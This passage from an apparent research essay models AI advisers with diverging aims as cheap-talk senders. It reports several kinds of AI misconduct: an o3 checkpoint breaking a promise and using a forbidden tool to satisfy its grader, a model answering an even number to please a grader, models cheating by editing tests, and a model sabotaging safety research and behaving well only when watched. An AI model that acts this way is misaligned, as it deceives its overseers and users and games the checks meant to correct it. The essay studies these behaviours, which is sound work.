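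They then tested a higher-stakes case. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could finish its coding task only by using it. Some documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at any cost and leadership that insisted on honesty. Other documents reversed these roles. The table shows the share of trials in which the model broke its promise.

| o3 checkpoint | Believes grader rewards finishing | Believes grader rewards honesty | Odds in first case relative to second |
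|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | about 2 times |
| Late | 87% | 9% | about 70 times |

The late checkpoint had already broken its promise in about 87% of trials before it saw any documents, so the belief that finishing was rewarded had little effect, and most of the change came from the belief that honesty was rewarded. In one transcript, which the researchers picked for its clarity, the late model recalled that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a serious failure. It reasoned that the grader would run the unit tests, then made the promise and used the tool anyway. A second test, in which the model faces trouble unless it falsifies regulatory reports, also showed a small gap at the early checkpoint and a large one at the late checkpoint.

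The method performed reasonably well where the researchers knew the answer. They trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one each to please the grader, the user and the leadership, and on short programming problems the measure was correct every time. On three other sets of tasks, the grader scored slightly higher than the user even for the version trained to please users. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to that version's weak training, and note that the original model already leaned toward the grader. They also tested models that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they cheated by editing the tests. On one style choice, the average grader gap was 33 percentage points in the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the version that cheated. In another model, Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15.

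However, the evidence for growth during training comes from one run of one model family, on mostly short tasks, and the researchers had to revise the documents many times before the method worked reliably. vigji (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, 2026) tried to replicate the result on OLMo 3, using published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, but did not find the effect. OLMo's training may not have produced reward-seeking, or the documents may not have changed what the model acted on. Højmark and colleagues warn that their method can't easily separate these explanations when it finds nothing.

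### A constant goal without a constant bias

The late checkpoint's behaviour makes sense if the model prefers higher scores to lower ones and its beliefs about the score have changed, although it looks erratic to someone who records only whether the model keeps promises. A sender like this could have coherent preferences without having a fixed bias parameter b.

Suppose the savings adviser cares only about its score. It thinks there is a probability q that the grader likes users to invest 0.10 more than is wise, and a probability 1 − q that the grader wants exactly the wise share. With squared losses in both cases, its expected score is

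−q(a − θ − 0.10)² − (1 − q)(a − θ)² = −(a − θ − 0.10q)² − 0.01q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on the action, so the adviser behaves exactly like Crawford and Sobel's sender with b = 0.10q. At q = 0.4 the bias is 0.04 and the best equilibrium has four cells. If something in the conversation suggests a strict grader and q falls to 0.1, the bias is 0.01 and seven cells are possible. At q = 0.8 the bias is 0.08 and only three are possible. The adviser's goal is the same in all three cases. An analyst who knows q can use the theory as it stands, but a measurement of b made under one set of beliefs won't predict the adviser's behavior under another.

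The model's belief may also be wrong. In work on models that reason about their own oversight, OpenAI describes a model that correctly recognises a test of its alignment but wrongly concludes that the grader rewards following every instruction. The adviser could therefore diverge because it misreads its developer, even if no grader had ever rewarded exaggeration.

The calculation also assumes that the adviser thinks the grader scores what the user does with her money. Graders in post-training usually see only the answer, not what follows from it. If the adviser thinks its grader scores the stated figure m, its payoff is −(m − θ − 0.10q)². This payoff depends directly on the message and not on the user's action, so the cheap-talk model no longer applies. With q = 0.4, the adviser reports θ + 0.04 and has no reason to report more once the user learns to subtract 0.04. The user cannot distinguish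 this adviser, which calculates its report to earn reward, from one that adds 0.04 out of habit, until the first adviser's belief about the grader changes.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) includes a clear example of a model responding to the score instead of the user's request. A user asked a late o3 checkpoint for a random odd number. A stray block of metadata in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

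### Why varied training favours general strategies

Reinforcement learning can strengthen an unrewarded trait if the trait tends to accompany rewarded behaviour. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation, which biologists use to relate changes in a trait's average level to its covariance with reproductive success. The paper substitutes reward for reproductive success. In a small artificial system whose reward depended only on the hidden quality of each action, traits became more common during training if they correlated positively with quality and rarer if they correlated negatively. Shapira and colleagues proved a result about sycophantic agreement that also depends on a covariance with reward.

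A covariance alone doesn't explain why a model would learn to track its grader when a separate habit for each task could earn the same reward. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, offers a quantitative framework for the pressures that make traits spread. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking.

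If a fixed amount of training is divided equally among n environments, a habit useful in only one of them gets 1/n of the practice. If practice in other environments counts half as much as practice in the environment itself, a general strategy gets the equivalent of (1 + 0.5(n − 1))/n of the practice in each environment. With one environment, the two shares are equal. With ten, the habit gets 0.10 and the general strategy 0.55. With a hundred, they get 0.01 and about 0.51.

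*Physics of RL*, an earlier post, gives a fuller version. In each environment the model either reasons about reward or doesn't, and each approach has its own skill, which improves with use. Reward-seeking can become dominant if it starts out more effective or improves faster, and the skill local to that environment doesn't catch up in time. Adding environments helps whichever skill transfers better. In the simulations, even a model that was initially very unlikely to reason about reward came to do so once training was varied enough.

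These conclusions assume that reasoning about reward gives some advantage on average and transfers at least as well as local skills. The post also assumes that getting better at a task one way doesn't help with doing it the other way, which it calls unrealistic. A commenter objected that arithmetic also generalises well but isn't reward-seeking. Another thought that narrower drives might make the most effective strategies easier to find. So varied training may favour general competence, or a general disposition to do what users intend, as much as a preoccupation with graders.

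If the prediction is right, the kind of training matters for b. A shop's chatbot that learned a single task is more likely to have a fixed habit, which the receiver can decode but to which the incentive conditions don't apply. A general assistant with long and varied reinforcement learning is more likely to compare the consequences of its answers, and to do so using beliefs that change from one conversation to the next.

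### Do a model's choices fit one utility function?

Evidence that models have goals over outcomes comes mostly from asking them to choose. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, described pairs of outcomes to language models and asked which they preferred. They then looked for a single set of utilities that would reproduce the answers. Their model gives each outcome x an average utility μₓ and a noise level σₓ, and the probability of choosing x over y is

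Φ((μₓ − μ_y)/√(σₓ² + σ_y²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Close utilities mean near-random choices, and distant ones mean almost certain choices. A single set of utilities fitted the choices well, and fitted them better in more capable models. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems emerge as models grow.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) replicated the basic finding in seven recent models, using the same procedure with outcomes concerning religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices held back from fitting, and 88.9% in the worst of the 28 combinations of model and topic. The choices were also largely transitive, meaning that a model that preferred A to B and B to C generally preferred A to C.

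Critics dispute what this coherence shows, partly because a model's choices can depend on context. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that a model's ranking of countries shifts with the setting in which it is deployed. A utility function could therefore fit the choices in each setting almost perfectly but differ from one setting to the next. The order of the options can also affect the results. If researchers average over both orders, a model that always picks the first option will look exactly indifferent, although it is choosing by position and not expressing a preference.

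Another objection is that a model's answers about its preferences may not match what it does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* describes a gap between models' fitted utilities and their behaviour. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) reports that an attempt to use models' preferences as an incentive for better work had no reliable effect. It also cites one study that found only moderate coherence in models' choices of what to do, and another in which different models stated almost identical values but often did not act in line with them. Similar training text perhaps explains this close agreement better than goals that each model formed separately.

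*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) applied a stricter standard, though to a model's judgements of a person's preferences rather than to its own preferences. If a model judges that someone would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, it should also judge that she would pay $10 to exchange the second for the first. The paper concluded that no single utility function could faithfully summarise such answers. If an adviser that learned to please has inconsistent estimates of what would please her, the figures it aims at will also be inconsistent, even if its objective never changes.

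This evidence is not very relevant to b. A model may rank religions and policies consistently and have no preference between a user investing 0.50 of her savings and investing 0.54. To establish a bias, researchers would have to vary the state, find which action the model favours in each, and show that its messages change when the receiver's response to them changes. The model's choices wouldn't need to be perfectly consistent. With b = 0.04, a sender whose state lies a distance d above the boundary at 0.51 gains only 0.82d by sending the right message instead of the one below. Mistakes near the boundary therefore reduce the sender's payoff only slightly, and researchers could still recognise the cells if the model made one occasionally.

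### Models that know their bias

Hasani Balyani and colleagues came closest to this test by telling eight models the state, the payoffs and the value of b, then collecting about 39,600 messages. By default, the models mostly announced θ + b. At b = 0.01, 99.5% of reports were within 0.002 of it. A receiver can recover θ from such reports by subtracting b, so this isn't an equilibrium. Informativeness fell as b rose, as the theory predicts, but at b = 0.12 it was still about 4.5 times the equilibrium level (pooled without Llama 3.3, which too often broke the required format). Instructions to maximise payoff or to be honest made almost no difference. When the prompt supplied the number of equilibrium cells, the models with extended reasoning stated the cells in 20% to 99% of messages, depending on the model and the bias, while the others almost never did. But using the cells would have lowered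 their payoff, because the receiver was a statistical program that estimated E[θ|m] from the messages and had no strategy of its own. With this receiver, a sender with b = 0.04 loses only 0.0016 by revealing everything, compared with 0.0148 in the four-cell equilibrium. Announcing θ + b would also be the best policy toward a listener who takes figures literally, so the reports don't show whether the models were pursuing the stated payoff or just adding two numbers from the prompt. In either case the payoff came from the prompt, and a model that favours θ + 0.04 on request may have no such preference otherwise.

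## Divergence that changes with the state and the context

A sender can have real preferences over what the receiver does and still want a different offset in each state. The savings adviser trained by a partly checking rater is one example. It aims at wθ + (1 − w)μ, where μ is her prior guess and w the weight she gives to what she can check. With w = 0.75 and μ = 0.5, the divergence is

β(θ) = 0.25(0.5 − θ)

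The divergence averages zero, so an analyst who used the average as b would predict that the adviser reveals everything, which would be badly wrong.

### The boundary condition

The derivation for a constant bias needs only one change. For neighbouring boundaries t(j−1) < t(j) < t(j+1), the ideal action of a sender at t(j) is now t(j) + β(t(j)), and it must still lie halfway between the midpoints of the two cells, so

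t(j) + β(t(j)) = [t(j−1) + 2t(j) + t(j+1)]/4

which rearranges to

t(j+1) − 2t(j) + t(j−1) = 4β(t(j))

The left side is the length of the cell above the boundary minus the length of the cell below it, so the upper cell is longer if the divergence at the boundary is positive and shorter if it is negative. The condition depends only on the divergence at the boundaries, provided that the sender's ideal action θ + β(θ) always rises with θ.

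Dilmé (2022), in *Strategic Communication with a Small Conflict of Interest*, derives a simple rule for small divergences. Let L be the length of the cell that contains θ. Moving up by one cell, a distance of about L, changes the length by 4β(θ), so L² changes at a rate of about 8β(θ). How vague the advice is at one state therefore depends on the divergence at other states, because changes in cell length accumulate along the scale.

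### An adviser that pulls toward the middle

For the adviser with β(θ) = 0.25(0.5 − θ), suppose the first cell runs from 0 to t, with t below 0.5. The condition makes the second cell longer by 4β(t) = 0.5 − t, so its length is 0.5 whatever t is. The third cell is then 0.5 − t long, which brings the total to 1. A fourth would need a negative length, so three cells is the maximum.

Any t between 0 and 0.5 gives an equilibrium, and the user does best with t = 0.25. The boundaries are then 0.25 and 0.75, and she invests 0.125, 0.5 or 0.875 of her savings. At the lower boundary, the adviser's preferred investment is 0.3125, which is 0.1875 away from both 0.125 and 0.5. Her expected loss is 0.0130, whereas an analyst who set b = 0 would predict zero.

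The middle cell is twice as long as the others, so the advice is vaguest around a wise share of 0.50, even though that is where the adviser and the user agree completely on what she should do. As with a constant bias, claims that run against the adviser's interest are more precise. Here, those are claims that the user should invest very little or nearly everything.

Gordon (2011), in *Iteratively Stable Cheap Talk*, calls a divergence inward if the sender wants a higher action than the receiver at the lowest state and a lower one at the highest. To choose among the equilibria, he proposes testing whether the parties return to an equilibrium when they start near it and each in turn responds optimally to the other's last strategy. This test selects the equilibrium with the most cells when the bias is constant, but the one with one cell fewer than the maximum in inward games that are symmetric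 around the middle.

The reason is easier to see with a slightly stronger pull, w = 0.7. The three-cell equilibrium now has boundaries at about 0.22 and 0.78, and the user's loss is 0.0161. If both boundaries start a little too high, each round of responses increases the error by about 7% until the top cell vanishes, leaving two cells divided at 0.5. The user's loss is then 0.0208. At w = 0.75 the error stays the same size, because the shifted boundaries are also an equilibrium. The usual assumption that the parties will find the most informative equilibrium is therefore less safe for an adviser that flatters its users' prior beliefs than for one with a constant bias.

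With a constant bias the sender always wants the receiver to be better informed, since its expected loss is hers plus b². With an inward divergence it may not. Write the divergence as k(θ − 0.5), so that k = w − 1 for an adviser trained by a rater whose prior guess is 0.5. The adviser's expected loss is then

(1 + 2k) × (the user's loss) + k²/12

Below k = −0.5 the first factor is negative, and the adviser is worse off the more the user learns. Suppose a rater can check very little, so that w = 0.25 and the adviser aims only at figures between 0.375 and 0.625. Under babbling the user invests 0.5, and the adviser's loss is only 0.0052. With two cells she invests 0.25 or 0.75, which reduces her loss from 0.0833 to 0.0208 but raises the adviser's to 0.0365. The adviser can't avoid this by keeping quiet. Once she takes its messages seriously, an adviser that sees a wise share of 0.60 would rather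 she invested 0.75 than 0.25, although it would much prefer 0.5. In *Communication in Settings with No Transfers*, Melumad and Shibano (1991) found the same for organisations and regulators, where communication helps the decision maker and harms the informed party if they disagree enough.

### When the users are optimists

If the users expect 0.66 instead of 0.5, the divergence is 0.25(0.66 − θ), which averages 0.04. A constant bias of 0.04 would give four cells and a loss of 0.0132. With the varying divergence, the boundary condition permits at most two cells, divided at 0.34, and the loss is 0.0272. An analyst who used the average would therefore understate the loss by about half.

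Users who expect 0.5 but give the best ratings to figures 0.04 above their own estimates would produce the same divergence. The developer therefore could not learn which kind of rater had produced the adviser's aims by measuring those aims more accurately.

### An adviser that overstates extremes

With the opposite sign, β(θ) = 0.25(θ − 0.5), the adviser would overstate the prospects of a promising business and understate those of a doubtful one. Raters who reward bold answers might produce such an adviser.

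If d(j) is the distance of boundary j above 0.5, the boundary condition becomes d(j+1) = 3d(j) − d(j−1). Distances that shrink by a constant factor r satisfy it if r² − 3r + 1 = 0, and the root below 1 is 0.382. Starting from the top of the scale, the boundaries therefore lie at 1, 0.691, 0.573, 0.528 and so on, with a mirror image below 0.5. There are infinitely many cells, and they get narrower toward 0.5, where the adviser and the user agree. An adviser that sees exactly 0.5 can say so and be believed.

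There are also equilibria with any finite number of cells, and a few are enough to capture most of the benefit.

| Cells | User's expected loss |
|---|---|
| 1 (babbling) | 0.0833 |
| 2 | 0.0208 |
| 3 | 0.0101 |
| 4 | 0.0069 |
| 6 | 0.0055 |
| Infinitely many | 0.0052 |

The two outermost cells cause about 94% of the remaining loss, so extra precision near the middle would reduce it only slightly. A user could not easily tell the infinite equilibrium from one with six stock phrases.

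Gordon proved in 2010 that in any such game, equilibria exist either with every number of cells up to some maximum or with every finite number. If the divergence is outward, meaning that the sender wants more extreme actions than the receiver at both ends of the scale, they always exist with every finite number. Every finite equilibrium then fails his stability test, because adding a cell starts a process that does not return to the original equilibrium.

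Economists have found outward divergences in several institutions. *Cheap Talk and the Fed* (Stein, 1989) studies a central bank that wants to manipulate expectations. The bank can credibly announce ranges for its goals, but not the exact goals. *The art of brevity* (Alonso and Rantakari, 2022) shows that this game is equivalent to one in which the sender's preferred action is a fixed multiple, greater than 1, of the receiver's. The paper describes the same pattern inside companies, where a division manager cares more about local conditions than headquarters does, and headquarters cares more about coordinating the divisions. When conditions are unusually good or unusually bad, the manager wants a stronger response than headquarters would choose. The manager therefore exaggerates in both directions and has a reason to be truthful only when conditions are normal.

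A sender's institution does not determine whether the sender is inward or outward. Dilmé treats a central banker as an inward sender, because the bank may want private investment to stay closer to a long-run target than current conditions warrant. He also notes that overconfident experts are outward senders and underconfident experts are inward ones. By the same reasoning, a language model that trusts its own evidence more than its users do would be an outward sender.

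Alonso and Rantakari asked whether longer conversations or a mediator could improve on a single message. They usually can when the bias is constant, because noise in the message weakens the sender's incentive to exaggerate. But if the divergence is linear and outward and all states are equally likely, nothing can improve on the infinite equilibrium for the user. Adding rounds of questions to a chatbot conversation might therefore help with an adviser that has a constant bias but be useless with one that has a linear outward divergence, which is smaller on average.

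The next table compares three advisers whose divergence has the same average absolute value, 0.0625. The last column gives the user's loss if she lets the adviser invest her savings.

| Divergence | Average with sign | Most cells | Loss from best advice | Loss if adviser decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 3 | 0.0197 | 0.0039 |
| Inward, 0.25(0.5 − θ) | 0 | 3 | 0.0130 | 0.0052 |
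| Outward, 0.25(θ − 0.5) | 0 | No limit | 0.0052 | 0.0052 |

Neither the average divergence nor its average size predicts how much the user learns. For small slopes, Dilmé's rule gives a loss of about k/36 for an outward divergence of slope k and twice that for an inward one of the same size. He also shows that when the conflict is small, a receiver does better by handing over the decision than by relying on advice, as in the first two rows. An agent that acts on a user's behalf could then serve her better than an adviser with the same aims, but she would have no defence if those aims turned out to be worse than she thought.

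### Why removing part of the divergence can make advice worse

When the bias is constant, reducing it never hurts the receiver in the most informative equilibrium. Dilmé shows that a smaller bias can hurt the receiver when the divergence is inward. In his example, a new central banker is as strict as the old one over one half of the scale and more lenient over the other, which makes the bank's announcements less informative.

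Suppose the savings adviser's developer notices that it urges users who ought to invest a lot to invest less, and retrains it so that its aims are correct for every wise share above 0.5. Below 0.5 it still overstates the share as before. If the first cell ends at some t below 0.5, the second cell is still 0.5 long. The second cell therefore ends above 0.5, where the divergence is now zero, so a third cell would have to be as long as the second, and there is no room for it. Only two cells remain, divided at 0.5. The user's loss rises from 0.0130 to 0.0208, even though the adviser's aims are now closer to her interests in half of all states and no further from them in the rest.

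The adviser's tendency to understate high figures had been useful to her. Because the adviser was biased against large investments, she could believe it when it recommended one, and this allowed the top cell to be short.

The repair does harm only if the user interprets the messages correctly and the adviser chooses them strategically. For a credulous user, who simply takes the action the adviser aims at, the repair reduces the expected loss from 0.0052 to 0.0026. Developers can avoid the problem by reducing the divergence by the same proportion in every state, which Dilmé shows always improves communication when the conflict is small. Reductions also help whenever the divergence is outward or has the same sign everywhere.

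### Senders that want the same action in every state

If a sales assistant is rewarded only for purchases, its objective is for the customer to buy, whether or not the product suits her. This objective does not depend on the state, so it cannot be represented as a fixed distance from the truth.

A constant bias arises when such a motive is mixed with concern for the user. Suppose the adviser's payoff is −c(a − θ)² + pa, where p is a commission on each unit invested and c is the weight on the user's interests. This payoff is highest at a = θ + p/(2c), so b = p/(2c). With c = 1, a commission of 0.08 gives a bias of 0.04. As c falls, b grows, and at c = 0.16 it reaches 0.25 and only the babbling equilibrium remains. At c = 0, b is undefined and the adviser wants the largest investment it can get. If two of its messages led to different investments, it would always send the one that led to the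 larger.

Lipnowski and Ravid (2020), in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, show that whether a purely self-interested sender can convey information depends on what the receiver can choose. In their example, a think tank advises a lawmaker on two reforms. Exactly one reform is good, and each is equally likely to be the good one. The think tank's payoff is 2 if the second reform passes, 1 if the first passes and 0 if neither does. The lawmaker will pass a reform only if its chance of being good is at least 3/4, and at exactly 3/4 is indifferent between passing it and passing neither.

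Honest recommendations are not an equilibrium, because the think tank would always recommend the second reform. In one equilibrium, it recommends the second reform whenever that reform is good and one-third of the time when it isn't. A recommendation of the second reform is then right with probability 1/(1 + 1/3) = 3/4. The lawmaker follows it half the time, so it is worth 1 to the think tank, the same as recommending the first reform. By making its preferred recommendation less reliable, the think tank removes its own incentive to overuse it. Lipnowski and Ravid prove that a sender with state-independent preferences generally becomes credible in this way.

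Their other examples are closer to commercial advisers. A broker earns a fee on every trade, so it wants the investor to move as far as possible from her current holding, in either direction. If her ideal holding is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 and she now holds 0.5, the broker can truthfully tell her whether to go up or down. With a fee of 0.05 per unit traded, she moves to 0.70 or 0.30, and the broker earns the same either way. A seller who wants to sell any one of several products can truthfully tell the buyer which is best for her. If there are two products, and the buyer's values for each product and for buying nothing are spread evenly from 0 to 1, naming the best one raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3.

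So a shopping assistant trained purely on sales may give reliable advice about which television to buy but worthless advice about whether to buy one, and no single value of b would represent both. The incentives are also fragile, because they depend on the sender being exactly indifferent between messages. Arieli, Gradwohl and Smorodinsky (2023), in *Informationally Robust Cheap-Talk*, studied the case where the receiver has a tiny amount of private information. With two states, the sender's best equilibrium survives only if it either reveals nothing or sometimes reveals one of the states for certain. The think tank's equilibrium meets this condition, because it recommends the first reform only when that reform is good.

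*Information Design in Cheap Talk* (Lyu and Suen, 2022) gives a more general account of which senders convey information. The sender publicly commits to how it will investigate which of two states holds, then reports whatever it likes. Whether it conveys information depends mostly on how each party's payoff from an action changes between the states, and less on whether the parties rank the actions alike in a given state. If their payoffs change in opposite directions, the sender conveys no information, even when the parties rank the actions identically in one state.

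An adviser with k below −1 prefers a smaller investment as the wise share rises. It agrees with the user perfectly at a wise share of 0.5 and almost agrees at nearby shares, but it conveys no information in any equilibrium. If two messages led to different investments, the adviser would choose the smaller investment when the wise share was higher.

### Differences between contexts

A divergence can depend on the context as well as on the fact the adviser is reporting. It might be larger for cafés than for bookshops, or change with the user's profile, the system prompt or a sign that someone is grading the answer. The effect of these features depends on whether the user can see them.

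If the adviser and the user both know the context, they play a separate game in each context, with its own bias b. Suppose the bias is 0.01 in half of all conversations and 0.08 in the rest. The user's average loss is 0.0148, and the average bias of 0.045 predicts a loss of 0.0147. The two are close because the loss rises nearly in proportion to the bias over this range. The average is a poor guide when the biases have opposite signs. If the bias is +0.08 for cafés and −0.08 for bookshops, the average is zero, which predicts no loss, but the user's loss is 0.0263 in both contexts. The average is also a poor guide when some biases are large. If the adviser is unbiased in half of the contexts and has a bias of 0.5 in the others, the average of 0.25 predicts babbling everywhere, but the user can learn everything in the unbiased half.

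A visible context may also tell the user something about the state. If she knows that nobody should put more than 0.3 of their savings into a café, and shares up to 0.3 are equally likely, then the same bias of 0.04 allows two cells instead of four. The advice then removes a little over half of the loss from having no advice, compared with five-sixths on the full scale. The effect of the bias depends on its size relative to her uncertainty about the state.

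The divergence also depends on how likely different states are. If higher states are more common, the receiver's best response lies above the midpoint of each cell, which brings her closer to a sender that wants high actions. In Dilmé's analysis, this works like a bias of her own that offsets part of the sender's. Alonso and Rantakari also found that changing how likely states are can reduce the expected conflict and still make communication worse. Two groups of users with different problems could therefore learn different amounts from the same adviser, even if its aims never changed.

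If the user cannot see the context, she has to interpret each message without knowing which game she is in, so variation across contexts acts as uncertainty about the bias.

Trained models provide examples of both. An Anthropic model learned to cheat on coding tasks and then sabotaged safety research. After safety training on ordinary chat prompts, it behaved well in tests that resembled chat but remained misaligned when it worked as an agent. A user generally knows whether she is chatting with a model or has set it to work on her files, so she could in principle treat the two as separate senders. The difference in behaviour came from what the safety training covered, and more varied safety training was an effective remedy. Telling the model during training that the cheating was acceptable was also effective. It still learned to cheat, but the bad behaviour no longer spread to other tasks.

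Beliefs about grading are harder for a user to observe. The late o3 checkpoint, which kept or broke its promise depending on what it believed about its grader, gave the supervisor no sign of that belief. In OpenAI's account of reward-seeking, the grader a model has in mind may be a reward model during training, an evaluator during testing or a monitor after release. The model may value approval for its own sake or seek it to protect another objective, for example by avoiding modification. In the second case, good behaviour under evaluation would be weak evidence of what the model aims at when it thinks nobody who could modify it is watching.

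To measure such a divergence, researchers would have to change the state and the context separately. In each context, they could give the adviser cases with different wise shares θ, let it make the investment itself, and plot the amount it invests against θ. A line with slope 1 indicates a constant bias, equal to the amount invested minus θ. A slope between 0 and 1 indicates that the adviser leans toward some favourite figure, and a slope above 1 indicates that it exaggerates extremes. A flat line indicates that it wants the same action in every state. Letting the adviser invest means researchers don't have to infer its aims from strategic messages, but it also turns the adviser into an agent, and that change of context brought the misalignment back in Anthropic's model.

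## Receivers who do not know or misjudge the bias

A researcher can plot the savings adviser's divergence by letting it invest, but the user it advises usually doesn't have that plot. In Crawford and Sobel's game, the user knows the bias b exactly, and the adviser knows that she does. A real user may know only how common various kinds of adviser are, or she may hold a definite but false belief about b. She and the adviser may also both be nearly right about b but unsure what the other believes about it. In some of these cases, she is better off than if she knew b.

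### Knowing the odds but not the bias

Morgan and Stocken (2003), in *An Analysis of Stock Recommendations*, studied investors who are unsure whether a financial analyst's interests match their own. Any such doubt rules out full revelation, even by an analyst who wants to be completely honest. If investors believed every report, a biased analyst would imitate an aligned one who had seen better news. Under certain conditions an aligned analyst can still convey bad news credibly, but never good news.

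For example, suppose three-quarters of savings advisers want exactly what is best for the user and the rest want her to invest as much as possible. In one equilibrium, an aligned adviser reports the wise share θ when it is below 2/3 and otherwise says "a lot", while the other kind always says "a lot". The user can trust a figure below 2/3 because only an aligned adviser would give it. When she hears "a lot", she invests 2/3, the average value of θ given that message, so an aligned adviser that sees a wise share of 0.9 cannot get her to invest more. Her expected loss is 0.0370. If she could tell the two kinds apart, it would be 0.0208, because she would learn θ from every aligned adviser and lose only when she met the other kind, who would tell her nothing.

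When the bias is small and known, the receiver does better to let the adviser decide than to rely on its advice. Here that would be a mistake, because one adviser in four would invest all her savings, and her expected loss would be 0.0833, as high as with no advice. Rush, Smirnov and Wait (2010), in *Communication Breakdown*, likewise found that a decision maker who is uncertain of an expert's bias may do best to keep control and ask for advice.

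### Why hiding the bias can help

The user in that example would gain from learning which adviser she had. But in *When mandatory disclosure hurts*, Li and Madarasz (2008) found many cases in which both parties do better if the bias stays hidden, because a strongly biased sender can then communicate more precisely.

Suppose the adviser's bias is equally likely to be 0.04 or 0.26. In one equilibrium, the user invests 0.14 after the message "low" and 0.60 after the message "high". Both kinds of adviser use both messages, and each is indifferent between them when its ideal investment, θ + b, is 0.37, halfway between the two actions. The mildly biased adviser therefore switches from "low" to "high" at θ = 0.33, and the strongly biased one at θ = 0.11.

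If the user knew that the bias was 0.26, these messages would stop being informative. A "low" message sent only in states near zero would lead her to invest almost nothing, and "high" would lead her to invest about 0.5. Even at θ = 0, the adviser's preferred investment is 0.26, which is closer to 0.5 than to zero, so it would always say "high". When she can't tell the advisers apart, the mildly biased one changes how she responds to both messages. It says "high" only above 0.33, which raises her investment after "high" to 0.60, and it says "low" often enough to raise her investment after "low" to 0.14. At θ = 0, the strongly biased adviser now says "low", because 0.14 is closer than 0.60 to its preferred 0.26.

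| Adviser's bias | User's loss if she knows it | User's loss if it is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.0132 | 0.0310 |
| 0.26 | 0.0833 | 0.0616 |
| Average | 0.0483 | 0.0463 |

The receiver gains slightly overall, but the mildly biased adviser conveys less than it could if she recognised it as mildly biased. Dimitrakas and Sarafidis (2006) also analysed a sender whose bias is private but follows a known distribution. Each sender switches messages where θ + b reaches the midpoint between two actions, however many values b can take.

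The gain is much larger when the possible biases point in opposite directions. Suppose the adviser has a hidden system prompt that is equally likely to give it a bias of +0.08 or −0.08. In either case, the adviser can state its ideal investment if that lies between 0.08 and 0.92, and the nearer limit otherwise. The user does best to follow the figure exactly. If she hears 0.60, for example, the wise share is equally likely to be 0.52 or 0.68, so her best response is 0.60. The adviser therefore usually gets the investment it wants and has no reason to exaggerate. The user's expected loss is 0.0057, compared with 0.0263 if she knew the direction of the bias. This equilibrium requires the two biases to be equally likely. If a positive bias were more common, she would discount the figures, and the adviser would again have a reason to inflate them.

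An adviser with a small bias might want to tell the user so. *Communicating Bias* (Bhattacharjee, Ghosh and Shekhar, 2024) adds a stage in which the sender can describe its bias before it learns the state. A single sender never truthfully reveals its bias in any pure-strategy equilibrium where the later advice is informative. A strongly biased sender wants to appear mildly biased, because the receiver then responds with higher actions. The receiver could try to reward honesty by playing an equilibrium with more cells whenever a sender admits to a large bias. But a reward large enough to keep the strongly biased sender honest would also make the mildly biased sender want to claim a large bias. Truthful disclosure becomes possible when two senders compete to advise the receiver, because a sender's claim then also affects whether it is hired.

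### Advisers who want to look unbiased

When a sender advises the same receiver repeatedly, its messages also affect what she believes about its bias. Sobel (1985) studied how credibility develops in this setting. Suppose a hostile adviser could gain 1 by lying today, but would then lose the trust it needs to gain 3 by lying about a larger decision next year. It will tell the truth for now. A good record on small questions is therefore weak evidence about how an adviser will behave on large ones.

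Concern for reputation can also make an honest adviser lie. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, considered an adviser with exactly the same preferences as the decision maker, when the decision maker suspects that the adviser may be biased toward one decision. Suppose half of all advisers are aligned but occasionally make mistakes, and the other half always recommend investing in a business. If the business turns out to be good, an adviser that recommended it still has only about an even chance of being aligned, because a biased adviser would have recommended it too. An adviser that warned against it is certainly aligned, so the mistaken warning improves its reputation more than correct advice would have.

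An aligned adviser that cares enough about its reputation will warn against good businesses to avoid seeming biased. Morris showed that if this concern is strong enough, the adviser conveys no information. This can happen even if the adviser wants a good reputation only so that people will act on its honest advice later. A developer that penalises a model whenever it sounds sycophantic could create a similar pressure, because an honest answer sometimes agrees with the user.

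Chung and Harbaugh, in *Biased Recommendations from Biased and Unbiased Experts*, tested a version of this effect that does not depend on repeated meetings. In each round, one of two projects was worth $10 to a client and the other nothing. The expert knew which was which and recommended one. The client could also take an outside option worth a random amount between $0 and $10, in which case the expert earned nothing. An unbiased expert earned $8 if the client chose either project, while a biased one earned $10 if the client chose project A and $5 for project B.

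If clients can't tell whether an expert is biased towards A, they should be suspicious of recommendations for A. An unbiased expert is then more likely to make a sale by recommending B, whichever project is good. Suppose half of experts are biased and the two projects are equally likely to be good. If biased experts always recommend A and unbiased experts are honest, a recommendation for A is right two-thirds of the time, while a recommendation for B is always right. Unbiased experts therefore start to recommend B even when A is good. This makes recommendations for B less credible, but it also removes honest recommendations for A, so those lose credibility faster. Unless experts are somewhat reluctant to lie, this continues until neither recommendation carries any information.

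Chung and Harbaugh ran four sessions, each with ten experts and ten clients. The table gives results from the last five rounds of each treatment.

| | Client knows the incentives | Client knows only the even odds |
|---|---|---|
| Biased expert recommends A when B is good | 41% | 56% |
| Unbiased expert recommends B when A is good | 10% | 51% |

Unbiased experts learned the advantage of recommending B gradually over the rounds, and clients were slower to learn. When the incentives were hidden, clients accepted 72% of recommendations for B, although the best response to the experts' actual behaviour was to accept 66%. When they knew the expert was biased, they made the opposite mistake and accepted only 45% of recommendations for A, when accepting 68% would have been best.

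The rise among unbiased experts was large and appeared in every session. The rise among biased experts is less certain, because every session used the same order of treatments and these experts may just have kept learning to lie. The unbiased experts also weren't fully aligned with their clients, since they wanted a sale even when the outside option was better.

### When the receiver guesses wrong

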